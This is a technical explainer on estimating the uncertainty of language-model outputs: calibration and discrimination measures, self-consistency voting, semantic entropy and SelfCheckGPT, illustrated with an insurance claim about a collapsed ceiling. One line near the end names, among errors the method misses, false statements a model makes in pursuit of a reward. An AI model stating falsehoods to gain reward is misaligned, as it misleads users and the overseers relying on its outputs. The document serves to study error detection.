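# Estimating the uncertainty of language-model outputs by repeated sampling, retrieval and tool checks

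## What is an uncertainty estimate, and how is a good one recognised?

A large language model is a program that produces text by continuing the text it receives. Businesses and researchers use these models to answer questions, extract facts from records and sort documents, and the models make mistakes at all of these tasks. An uncertainty estimate is a number that indicates how likely a single output is to be right. Most estimates run from 0 to 1, with higher numbers for answers that deserve more trust. Estimates in this form are usually called confidence scores.

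Suppose an insurer uses a model to classify claims, and a policyholder reports a collapsed kitchen ceiling. The policy covers a sudden escape of water but excludes gradual seepage. Given the loss adjuster's notes, the model returns "sudden escape of water, covered", followed by a paragraph of reasons. The insurer must decide whether to pay or pass the file to a claims handler. The wording doesn't help, because the paragraph would have been just as fluent if the model had mistaken a slow leak for a burst pipe. *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* (2026), which describes a prototype for processing insurance files such as medical records, lists this decision about when a confidence score should trigger human oversight among the topics that still need research.

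### Why the same prompt gives different answers

A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a raw score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities and draws the next token at random according to them. The new token joins the text and the procedure starts again. This is sampling. A setting called temperature, $T$, controls how strongly the draw favours the leading candidates:

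$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose that at $T = 1$ the classification of the ceiling claim begins with "sudden" with probability 0.6, "gradual" with 0.3 and "storm" with 0.1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes these to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and raising it to 2 changes them to about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. At any of these settings, a second run may well start with a different word, and the rest of the answer then follows from it. In practice, people sample at fairly high temperatures. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, used the developers' recommended temperatures for three open models, which were 1.0 for one and 0.6 for the other two.

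Commercial services often give different outputs for the same prompt even at temperature 0, where the model always takes the most likely token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post from an AI company, traces the cause to server load. The server processes simultaneous requests in batches, and batch size affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. Because the chip rounds after each addition, a different order can give a slightly different total. That difference can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen, after which the two texts diverge.

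Variation between runs therefore depends partly on settings, as well as on what the model has learned. Developers cannot always choose these settings. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells them to leave temperature out of their requests. *Create chat completion*, in OpenAI's programming reference, says that support for such parameters differs between models, particularly for newer reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

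### Ambiguity, missing knowledge and error

A model can spread its probability over several answers because the question is ambiguous or because the model lacks a fact. The question about the collapsed ceiling is ambiguous if the owner holds two policies and nobody specified which one it concerns. Even if the question is clear, the model may not know the wording of the exclusion clause. Uncertainty from ambiguity or noise in the task is called aleatoric, and uncertainty from missing knowledge is called epistemic. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that an ambiguous request calls for a clarifying question, while a missing fact calls for a document search or a referral to someone else. An experiment in *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) supports this, since clarifying the question greatly reduced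 the uncertainty in cases that the method had labelled ambiguous but had little effect where knowledge was missing.

The distinction has an exact form. Imagine many possible models, each with its own parameters $\theta$, all consistent with the training data. For a question $x$ and an answer $y$,

$$H\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[p(y \mid x,\theta)]\big) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(p(y \mid x,\theta))\big] + I(y;\theta \mid x)$$

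where $H$ is entropy, a measure of how widely probability is spread. The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is large when each model by itself hesitates between answers, which indicates ambiguity. The second is large when the models disagree with one another, which indicates that the training data did not settle the matter. Unfortunately a deployed language model is a single set of parameters. Applied to it literally, as Lin and colleagues note, the formula puts the second term at zero and files all uncertainty under ambiguity, even when ignorance is the real cause. Researchers fall back on rough substitutes.

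Neither kind of uncertainty is the same as the chance of being wrong. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) shows how much they can differ. Its dataset holds 539 questions in three matched versions. One version has a single right answer, one accepts any of several ("Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"), and one lacks the context needed to answer at all. If a question has $N$ equally good answers, a model that has learned them all may give each a probability of only $1/N$, so a correct answer looks like a guess. When the context was missing, the models hardly ever responded with a clarifying question. They settled on one reading and answered consistently, which made their uncertainty look low. Averaged over five models, all sixteen scoring methods did worse on both of these versions than on the single-answer version. Verbalised confidence (a probability of being right that the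 model states on request) suffered most from multiple valid answers, falling from 0.61 to 0.26 on a scale where 0 is random ordering and 1 is perfect. The five models are not recent, but a smaller check on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 found the same kind of decline.

### Where the scores come from

The oldest source is the model's own token probabilities. Multiplying them gives the probability of a whole answer $y$ of $L$ tokens:

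$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{L} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) explains that long answers get tiny values, so analysts often take the $L$-th root. The quantity measures the probability of a particular wording, which is not quite the same as the probability that its content is true. It is also unavailable for many commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6.

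Verbalised confidence and sampling need no such access. For verbalised confidence, the developer asks the model in the prompt to state its confidence from 0 to 100 along with its answer. For sampling, the developer runs the same prompt several times and measures how much the answers agree, either by counting matching answers (the agreement score) or by measuring their spread over distinct meanings (semantic entropy).

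Other signals come from outside the model. A system can search for documents and check whether they support an answer, or it can hand part of the work to a tool, such as a code interpreter that adds up the repair invoices again. Such a check does not produce a probability by itself. The pipeline in *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) splits a response into short claims and checks each one with another model, a document store or a web search. It then converts each result into a number between 0 and 1 and adjusts these numbers using held-out examples.

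### Calibration

To judge any of these scores, one needs a set of past outputs with known results. Write $c_i$ for the score of output $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the output was correct and 0 if not. (From here on $y$ stands for correctness, no longer for the answer.) A score is calibrated if its values match observed frequencies:

$$\Pr(y = 1 \mid c = p) = p \quad \text{for every value } p \text{ that the score takes}$$

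Of all the claims scored 0.8, in other words, 80% should turn out to be right. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the departure from this ideal. The analyst sorts the $n$ outputs into bins $B_b$ by score, compares the average score in each bin with the share of correct answers there, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{|B_b|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_b) - \text{conf}(B_b)\big|$$

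The result depends on how many bins the analyst chooses and where their edges lie. The Brier score avoids bins by taking the mean squared difference between score and result:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (c_i - y_i)^2$$

A perfect Brier score is 0, and assigning a probability of 0.5 to every answer gives 0.25. Many researchers prefer the Brier score because forecasters get the lowest score on average by reporting the probabilities they actually believe. It also rewards separating easy cases from hard ones, so it doesn't measure calibration alone.

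Current models vary a good deal in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. In the question-answering test in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), almost all of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers fell in its top confidence band, where it stated about 98% confidence on average and was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was much better calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen models on 200 four-option questions and found Brier scores from 0.103 to 0.367. Guessing at random and stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five of the models did worse. The paper's main finding, that the most accurate model is not the best calibrated, has weaker support because the two models in question tie at a Brier score of 0.103.

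Developers can rarely look up a model's calibration figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of benchmark results but no calibration figures. Even if a model's figures were published, an insurer would want to measure calibration on its own claims.

### Discrimination

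Calibration alone is a weak requirement. If 60% of a model's classifications are correct, a program that attaches 0.6 to every one of them is perfectly calibrated, but the insurer cannot use the scores to decide which ones to check. The program lacks discrimination, the ability to rank correct answers above wrong ones. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half.

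$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(c^{+} > c^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c^{+} = c^{-})$$

Here $c^{+}$ is the score of the correct answer and $c^{-}$ is the score of the wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

For example, a model might classify three claims correctly, with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrongly, with scores of 0.7 and 0.4. There are six pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, and the correct one scores higher in all of them except 0.6 against 0.7, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Halving every score keeps each pair in the same order, so the AUROC stays at 5/6, but the average score drops from 0.68 to 0.34 while the model is still right 60% of the time.

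| Measure | Original scores | Halved scores |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Average score minus accuracy | +0.08 | −0.26 |
| Brier score | 0.172 | 0.263 |
| ECE, one bin | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| ECE, ten equal bins | 0.36 | 0.34 |

The ECE in the last row makes halving the scores look like a slight improvement in calibration, but the Brier score and the plain average both show calibration getting worse. ECE is unreliable here because the five claims are divided among ten bins, and a bin with only one or two claims gives very little information about calibration.

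A recent experiment in mathematics shows the same separation on a larger scale. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list open conjectures that it gave itself at least an even chance of resolving, with a probability for each. They removed the problems that were already solved or badly posed, which left 87. The average stated probability was 0.617, but the model solved only nine problems (10.3%). The ECE was 0.513, and the Brier score was 0.351, worse than if every problem had been assigned 0.5. The AUROC, however, was 0.714. The model solved 23.5% of the 17 problems with a stated probability of 0.75 or more, against 7.1% of the others. Nine successes are too few to estimate the AUROC precisely. Someone who knew the success rate in advance could have assigned 0.103 to every conjecture and achieved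 an ECE of zero and a Brier score of about 0.09, but those identical probabilities would not have helped them choose which problem to try first.

### Queues and thresholds

Which property matters more depends on what the insurer does with the score. If its handlers have time to check fifty files a day and start with the lowest scores, the insurer needs discrimination, because only the order counts. Halving all the scores would leave the queue unchanged. *Pinocchio* (2026), which presents a method for scoring the answers of models whose internals are hidden, gives a help-desk example in which reviewers working in order of score had to check 79% of the responses to bring the system's accuracy to 95%, compared with 100% in random order. The real saving is probably smaller, because if reviewers correct every error they see, they reach 95% before they have checked every response, even in random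 order.

A threshold is a different matter. Here the insurer pays automatically whenever the score reaches some value $t$ and sends everything else to a person. Two quantities describe the result. Coverage is the share of outputs that go through without review, and selective risk is the error rate among them:

$$\text{coverage}(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[c_i \ge t], \qquad \text{risk}(t) = \frac{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[c_i \ge t]\,(1-y_i)}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[c_i \ge t]}$$

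The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In the five-claim example, a threshold of 0.75 accepts two claims, both correct, so coverage is 40% and risk is zero. A threshold of 0.5 accepts four, one of them wrong, so coverage is 80% and risk is 25%. Plotting risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk–coverage curve, and the area under it summarises the score's performance in one number. In practice, a single point on the curve is often more useful. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026), a study of automated marking, reports the share of marks that a school could automate while keeping accuracy above a chosen target.

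Discrimination determines how good the available combinations of coverage and risk are, and calibration determines whether the insurer can choose one by reading the score as a probability. If the insurer will accept one wrong decision in twenty among the claims it pays automatically, a threshold of 0.95 on a calibrated score keeps the expected risk at or below 5%. With the halved scores in the example, even a threshold of 0.5 accepts nothing. Overconfidence is more harmful because it lets errors through. With scores like those of GPT-5.6 Sol above, a threshold of 0.95 could pass most answers at an error rate closer to 18% than to 5%. An insurer with enough labelled past claims can work around poor calibration on any scale by setting the threshold from observed error rates, but no threshold can compensate for a score that ranks wrong answers as high as right ones.

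## How does agreement among repeated answers become a confidence score?

The simplest way to turn repeated samples into a score is to count matching answers. Suppose the insurer runs the ceiling claim ten times, and seven runs end in "sudden escape of water", two in "gradual seepage" and one in "storm damage". The agreement score is the most common answer's share of the runs, which is 0.7. Counting is easy here because the model picks from a short list of labels. When a model answers in its own words, someone first has to decide which answers count as the same, and most methods in this section are ways of making that decision.

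### Counting identical answers

Voting over samples began as a way to get more answers right. In 2022 developers usually put reasoning questions to a model by chain-of-thought prompting, in which a few worked examples lead the model to write out its reasoning before its answer. The model took the likeliest token at every step, so it produced a single line of reasoning, and one early slip could spoil the result. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, proposed sampling many lines of reasoning instead. Their method, self-consistency, has three steps:

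1. Prompt the model with worked examples, as before.
2. Sample $n$ separate solutions at a temperature above zero.
3. Extract the final answer $a_i$ from each solution, ignore the reasoning, and return the most common answer.

In symbols, the returned answer is

$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a]$$

In one of their examples, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the problem is to find the distance between the stops. When Google's PaLM model chose the most likely token at each step, it subtracted only the first 20 miles and answered 40. Two sampled solutions reached the right answer, 25. One subtracted both distances from 60, and the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and then subtracted 20.

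The method relies on right answers matching each other more often than wrong ones do. Several sound arguments lead to the right answer, 25, while mistakes tend to produce different numbers. The right answer wins if it gets more votes than any single wrong answer, even without a majority. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, voting over 40 samples raised PaLM's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4%. UL2, the smallest of the four models in the study, improved from 4.1% to 7.3%.

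Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability that the model gave to the whole solution, adjusted for length. Accuracy on GSM8K was 74.1%, no better than with plain counting. The adjusted probabilities were so similar that they hardly separated good solutions from bad ones, so they added little to the information in the vote counts.

Their paper only briefly discusses using the votes as a confidence score. On the GSM8K problems, they found that accuracy was highly correlated with the share of samples that matched the winning answer. They suggested that low agreement could indicate that the model was unsure. Anyone who already takes a vote can compute this score without drawing more samples, which probably helps explain why it spread. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, lists several later uses, including deciding when to pass a question to a different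 model, how many samples to draw and when to withhold an answer.

For most of the models it tested, *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) drew 20 answers to each medical question, took the most common one as final, and computed a confidence score from the same 20 answers. The study could measure dangerous overconfidence only with repeated sampling, because a single output came with no such score. For DeepSeek-R1, a slower model, it drew only three answers. Three answers can all agree, split two to one, or all differ, so the score could take only three values.

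Written out, the agreement score is

$$A = \frac{1}{n}\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a]$$

*Mirror-Consistency* (2024) calls this the most common way of deriving confidence from samples. With ten samples split 7, 2 and 1, it gives 0.7. That figure is itself an estimate of how often the model would give this answer over many more runs, and its standard error is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{10}} \approx 0.14$$

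A second batch of ten could easily give 0.6 or 0.8. The score also runs a little high when two answers are about equally likely, because the formula always uses whichever answer is more common in the batch. If a model gives each of two answers exactly half the time, the agreement scores from batches of ten average about 0.62.

The score ignores how the remaining votes fall. A 7–3 split and a 7–1–1–1 split both give 0.7, although the second model is torn between more possibilities. Entropy takes every answer into account. If $p_a$ is the share of samples with answer $a$, the entropy is

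$$H = -\sum_a p_a \ln p_a$$

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. The 7–2–1 split has an entropy of 0.80 nats, while 7–3 has 0.61 and 7–1–1–1 has 0.94. Entropy is zero when all the samples agree. For ten samples, the maximum is $\ln 10$, about 2.30, when all ten differ. *HalluScan* (2026) divides by this maximum in its comparison of error-detection methods, which puts the result on a scale from 0 to 1. For the ceiling claim, this gives an uncertainty of 0.35, or a confidence of 0.65 if the insurer wants high numbers to mean trustworthy answers.

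The scores 0.7 and 0.65 both describe how often the model repeats itself, and without calibration neither is a probability of being right. Their scale also depends on the task. Ding points out that on four-option questions, agreement stays near or above one quarter even if the model picks at random. On competition problems with answers from 0 to 999, a model that guesses would rarely repeat an answer. An agreement score of 0.4 could therefore be close to guesswork on the four-option questions but a meaningful signal on the competition problems.

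### When the wording varies

Measuring agreement requires a program that can detect when two answers match. For that reason, Wang and colleagues limited their method to questions with a fixed set of possible answers. They added that it could in principle extend to open text if there were a good way to judge whether two answers agree or contradict each other.

The insurer runs into the problem as soon as it asks an open question such as "What caused the ceiling to collapse?" One run returns "A pipe burst upstairs". Another returns "The collapse was due to a burst pipe on the floor above", and a third finds yet another way of putting it. To a program that compares strings of characters, these are three different answers. Ten such wordings of one cause would get the same score as ten entirely different causes:

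| Ten samples, all worded differently | Agreement, by string | Entropy, by string | Agreement, by meaning | Entropy, by meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cause | 0.1 | 2.30 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Three causes, split 7–2–1 | 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.7 | 0.80 |
| Ten causes | 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.1 | 2.30 |

All three sets look as uncertain as ten samples can be when their answers are compared as strings. The third set is still that uncertain when the answers are compared by meaning, but the first is fully certain.

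Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning before measuring their entropy. They illustrate it with the question "What is the capital of France?" Suppose a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy over these three answers is 0.94. But "Paris" and "It's Paris" mean the same thing, and adding their probabilities together lowers the entropy to 0.33, so most of the original entropy came from differences in phrasing.

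### Computing semantic entropy

The best-known version of the method comes from *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024), a *Nature* paper that extended the earlier work. As in self-consistency, the researchers began by sampling repeatedly, in this case drawing ten answers to each question at temperature 1. They also drew one answer at temperature 0.1, took it as the model's best answer, and checked whether it was correct.

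The next step sorts the samples into clusters, using entailment. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "A pipe burst in the upstairs bathroom" entails "A pipe burst", but the second does not entail the first, since the pipe could have been in the kitchen. Semantic entropy puts two answers in the same cluster only if each entails the other, so these two would be separated because they differ in meaning, even though they are compatible.

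A natural language inference (NLI) model can make this judgement. It classifies the relation between two texts as entailment, contradiction or neither. Kuhn and colleagues used the NLI model DeBERTa-large, which has about 1.5 billion parameters and runs much faster than the large model whose answers it compares. Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 for sentence-length answers because they found that, with a suitable prompt, it agreed well with human judges. Both groups included the question in the comparison, because the word "Paris" asserts nothing on its own and so cannot entail anything. As a reply to "What is the capital of France?", it is equivalent to "The capital of France is Paris."

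The clusters are built up one answer at a time:

1. The first answer starts a cluster.
2. The program compares the next answer, in both directions, with one member of each existing cluster.
3. If it finds a match, it adds the answer to that cluster. If not, the answer starts a new cluster.

Clustering ten answers takes nine comparisons if they all have the same meaning and 45 if they all have different meanings. Checking only one member per cluster is safe as long as A matches C whenever A matches B and B matches C, but the judgments of NLI models do not always follow this rule.

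After clustering, the program adds up the probabilities of the answers in each cluster and divides by the total for all the samples. Write $p(s \mid x)$ for the probability that the model gives to answer $s$ when asked question $x$. Farquhar and colleagues adjust this probability for length by taking its $L$-th root for an answer of $L$ tokens. The probability of cluster $C_k$ is then

$$P(C_k \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{s \in C_k} p(s \mid x)}{\sum_{s} p(s \mid x)}$$

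and the semantic entropy is the entropy of these cluster probabilities:

$$\text{SE}(x) = -\sum_k P(C_k \mid x)\,\ln P(C_k \mid x)$$

Three sampled answers to the ceiling question might be "A pipe burst" with probability 0.30, "It was a burst pipe" with 0.10, and "Water seeped in over several months" with 0.10. The first two mean the same thing, so they form one cluster with a total probability of 0.40. The third forms its own cluster with 0.10. Dividing each cluster's probability by their sum, 0.50, gives 0.8 and 0.2, so the semantic entropy is 0.50 nats.

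The 2023 paper used a slightly different estimate, an unweighted average of the logarithms of the cluster probabilities. OATML, the Oxford research group behind both papers, reports in its blog post *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* that the weighted version worked much better, and that software bugs had made the method's results in the 2023 paper much worse than they should have been. The 2023 figures are therefore a poor guide to how well the method works.

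The confidence score is only as reliable as the clustering. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 generated answers by hand and found that their entailment check was right 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on another. The program can wrongly separate answers or wrongly merge them. Asked when a British broadcaster launched its digital service, Llama 2 sometimes gave the full date, 1 October 1998, and sometimes only the year. The program put these in separate clusters and flagged a correct answer as unreliable. It also treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer, although the question asked which of them encephalitis inflames. Wrongly merging answers is worse for the insurer because it lowers the entropy and can hide an error. OATML recommends checking actual examples before using the method in production. For an insurer, that would mean checking whether the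 program separates a burst pipe from a leaking one.

### When token probabilities are hidden

The formula above needs token probabilities, which GPT-4 did not reveal when the *Nature* team ran its experiments. For such models the team used discrete semantic entropy, which replaces each cluster's probability with its share of the samples:

$$P(C_k \mid x) \approx \frac{|C_k|}{n}$$

Each sampled answer then counts equally. The three samples above split 2–1, which gives 0.64 nats instead of 0.50. Ten samples split 7–2–1 by meaning give a discrete semantic entropy of 0.80 nats, as before. For answers from a fixed list, discrete semantic entropy is the ordinary entropy of the votes. The two versions converge as the number of samples grows, and Farquhar and colleagues found that they performed about equally well with ten samples.

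Counting does have a bias. A small sample usually misses some of the rarer answers, and a meaning that never appears adds nothing to the entropy. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, confirmed that the discrete version comes out too low on average at typical sample sizes. Their remedy borrows from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species live in a forest from the ones they happened to catch. If many species turned up only once, there are probably more that nobody has seen yet. With $k$ meanings observed in $n$ samples, $f_1$ of them only once, the estimated number of meanings is

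$$\hat S = \frac{kn}{n - f_1}$$

For the 7–2–1 split this is $3 \times 10 / 9$, or about 3.3. The corrected entropy formula shrinks the observed shares to leave room for the missing meanings, and gives extra weight to rare ones because a small sample could easily have missed them. It raises the entropy of the ceiling claim from 0.80 to about 1.00. McCabe and colleagues tested their version on five small open models and four sets of questions, using a probability-based estimate from 100 samples as the true value. Their version was closer to that value than plain counting in all twenty combinations. *SENECA* (2026) offers another correction for the same bias. Such a correction can change the order of the insurer's review queue because it changes some questions' scores more than others.

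### Similarity by degrees

Clustering requires a yes-or-no decision about whether each pair of answers means the same thing. Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023) argue in *Generating with Confidence* that similarity in meaning is often a matter of degree. For example, a model asked which city had Zeus as its patron god might answer "Olympia" in one run and "Greece" in another, which are neither the same answer nor completely different ones. The paper's methods keep the degree of similarity between answers and require only their text.

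The procedure treats each of the $n$ sampled answers as a point in a network. An NLI model estimates the probability $a_{ij}$ that answer $i$ entails answer $j$, and the link between the two points has a weight equal to the average of both directions. From these weights one can compute

$$w_{ij} = \frac{a_{ij} + a_{ji}}{2}, \qquad D_{ii} = \sum_j w_{ij}, \qquad L = I - D^{-1/2}\,W D^{-1/2}$$

$W$ is the table of all the weights, $D_{ii}$ is the total weight of the links at answer $i$ (including its similarity to itself), and $I$ is the identity matrix. The matrix $L$, which mathematicians call the graph Laplacian, describes how the network holds together. Its eigenvalues $\lambda_k$ give a soft count of the meanings:

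$$U_{\text{EigV}} = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \max(0,\, 1 - \lambda_k)$$

This works because of a classical theorem: if every link is either 0 or 1, the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of separate groups in the network. The 7–2–1 split forms three groups, so the formula gives exactly 3. Partial links can give a fractional count. For two answers with similarity $w$, the formula gives $2/(1+w)$, which is 2 if they have nothing in common and 1 if they are equivalent. If "Olympia" and "Greece" had a similarity of 0.5, they would count as about 1.33 meanings.

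A simpler measure divides answer $i$'s link total by the number of samples, giving $D_{ii}/n$, its average similarity to all the samples. If answers either match completely or not at all, every link is 1 or 0 and this measure equals the agreement score. The seven matching answers for the ceiling then score 0.7 each, the two "seepage" answers score 0.2 each and the "storm" answer scores 0.1. A third measure, eccentricity, uses the network to place the answers in space and scores each by its distance from the centre.

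Lin and colleagues distinguish uncertainty, which applies to a question, from confidence, which applies to a particular answer. Entropy and the soft count of meanings measure uncertainty, so they are the same for every answer to a question, while the link total measures confidence in one answer. If the insurer's system showed its handlers the "storm" run, the entropy would still be 0.80, and only the score of 0.1 would show that the model rarely gives that answer. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, scores for individual answers were generally better at predicting whether an answer was right.

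Those experiments covered three sets of questions and four models: OPT, Llama, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. For Llama on trivia questions, keeping only the half of the questions with the best link-total scores raised accuracy from 62% to about 90%. The choice of network measure made little difference, but measuring similarity by entailment worked better than merely checking that answers did not contradict each other. In one example, a model was asked why the plague that struck Athens was so devastating. Its answers included "There's no cure", "a large flock of birds" and "Soldiers returning from battle". Few of these contradict one another, so a contradiction test would rate the model as fairly certain, even though an entailment test finds almost no agreement among the answers.

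Researchers have since proposed many variations. Kernel language entropy, as *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) describes it, turns the network of similarities into another kind of matrix and computes an entropy from its eigenvalues. *Embedding Graph Kernel Entropy (EGKE)* (2026) lists several more, including semantic density and a version of semantic entropy based on each answer's nearest neighbours. McCabe and colleagues caution that such refinements add settings to choose and produce scores that are harder to interpret. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a recent benchmark for error detection, still includes the original method, semantic entropy with two-way entailment, although it uses a different NLI model to form the clusters.

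### Long answers

Two full-page reports on the same claim almost never have the same meaning, because one mentions something the other leaves out. Comparing whole reports would make almost every long answer look uncertain, and a claims handler still wouldn't know which sentence to check.

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, score each sentence separately. Their method starts from the main answer, the one that the user will read, and draws $N$ further answers to the same prompt (20 in their experiments). It then checks every sentence of the main answer against every sample. In the most accurate of their five versions, a language model receives one sample and one sentence and has to reply yes or no to the question of whether the sample supports the sentence. A yes counts as 0, a no as 1 and anything else as 0.5. The score of sentence $i$ is the average over the samples:

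$$S(i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} x_{ij}$$

where $x_{ij}$ is the value for sentence $i$ and sample $j$. A sentence that only five of the 20 samples support gets 0.75, and high scores mean that it is probably false. The reasoning is the same as for short answers: facts that the model has learned should recur from sample to sample, and invented details should change.

Another version replaces the yes-or-no question with an NLI model's estimate of the probability that the sample contradicts the sentence. The version that needs the least computation finds the word in the sentence that occurs least often across all the answers. If a date or a place name appears in the main answer and in almost none of the others, the model may well have made it up.

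To test these ideas, Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style articles, mostly about people, and labelled all 1,908 sentences by hand. Only 27% of the sentences were fully accurate. The table shows how well some of the methods picked out inaccurate and accurate sentences, measured by the area under the precision–recall curve on a scale of 0 to 100. A high score means that a method finds most of the target sentences with few false alarms.

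| Method | Finding inaccurate sentences | Finding accurate sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 73.0 | 27.0 |
| GPT-3's average token probability | 83.2 | 54.0 |
| Rarest word | 85.6 | 58.5 |
| NLI model | 92.5 | 66.1 |
| Yes-or-no question | 93.4 | 67.1 |

Errors were so common that random order already scores 73, so the 93.4 is less impressive than it looks. The right-hand column is a better guide to the method's value. It still shows a clear gain over the model's own token probabilities, but a score of 67 leaves many mistakes. When the researchers checked the sentences against the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article instead of the samples, the yes-or-no version's score in that column rose to 73.1.

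The best version also takes a lot of computation. The articles averaged eight sentences, so 20 samples mean about 160 yes-or-no questions per article. And because each sentence gets a single score, the method cannot separate a true statement from a false one in the same sentence.

Farquhar and colleagues used a different method for long text, scoring each factual claim separately. A language model lists the claims in a paragraph and, for each claim, writes six questions that the claim would answer. The model that wrote the text then answers each question three times without seeing the claim. For each question, the program computes the semantic entropy of the three answers together with the claim, then averages the six results. They explain that regenerating each sentence would not have worked because the new sentence might describe a person's family when the original described their profession.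 They tested the method on GPT-4's biographies of 21 little-known people, which contained 150 claims, 45 of them false. It ranked the claims better than asking GPT-4 directly whether each one was likely to be true. Most of its mistakes came from poorly targeted questions.

The network measures also have a counterpart for long text. *LUQ* (2024) notes that SelfCheckGPT compares only the main answer with the samples. LUQ's score instead averages the entailment between pairs of answers, so it measures how consistent the model's answers are on the topic as a whole.

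### The *Nature* study and its limits

The study by Farquhar and colleagues made semantic entropy widely known, though its results are now of historical interest. Apart from the biographies, it tested six open models: Llama 2 Chat in three sizes, Falcon Instruct in two and Mistral Instruct in one. The questions came from five public collections covering trivia, general knowledge, biology, real Google searches and simple maths, with 400 test questions from each. Some collections normally supply a passage containing the answer, but the researchers removed these passages because the models made too few mistakes with them to study. GPT-4 judged whether each answer matched the reference answer, and the researchers checked GPT-4's judgements against human ones.

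Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The alternatives were well behind:

| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True): show the model its sampled answers and ask whether the best one is true | 0.698 |
| Entropy of the token sequences, ignoring meaning | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal activations | 0.687 |

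Grouping answers by meaning accounted for the gap of about 0.1 between the first and third rows. The result also stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. P(True) seemed to improve as models grew, and the researchers thought it might become more competitive with very capable models.

The method is meant to catch confabulations, the paper's term for answers that are wrong and also arbitrary, in the sense that another run with the same prompt may give a different answer. These are a narrower group than hallucinations, a word people often use for any fluent falsehood from a language model. In the paper's example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes named the right variant of a protein, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, G12D.

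Other errors do not vary in this way. Farquhar and colleagues name three kinds that they do not expect the method to detect:

- consistent mistakes learned from faulty training data, such as common misconceptions
- false statements that a model makes in pursuit of a reward
- systematic failures of reasoning or generalisation

In all of these cases the samples can agree perfectly, so the entropy is zero and the answer looks safe. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their network measures may also miss factual errors learned from the training text. They add that every method in this family fails at temperature 0, because the samples are then identical and contain no information about what else the model might have answered.

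How much this matters depends on how many of a model's errors are arbitrary. The *Nature* paper concluded that a substantial portion were. Semantic entropy detects only arbitrary errors, yet it outperformed a classifier trained on right and wrong answers, which can in principle learn to detect any kind of error. This evidence is indirect and comes from models from 2023.

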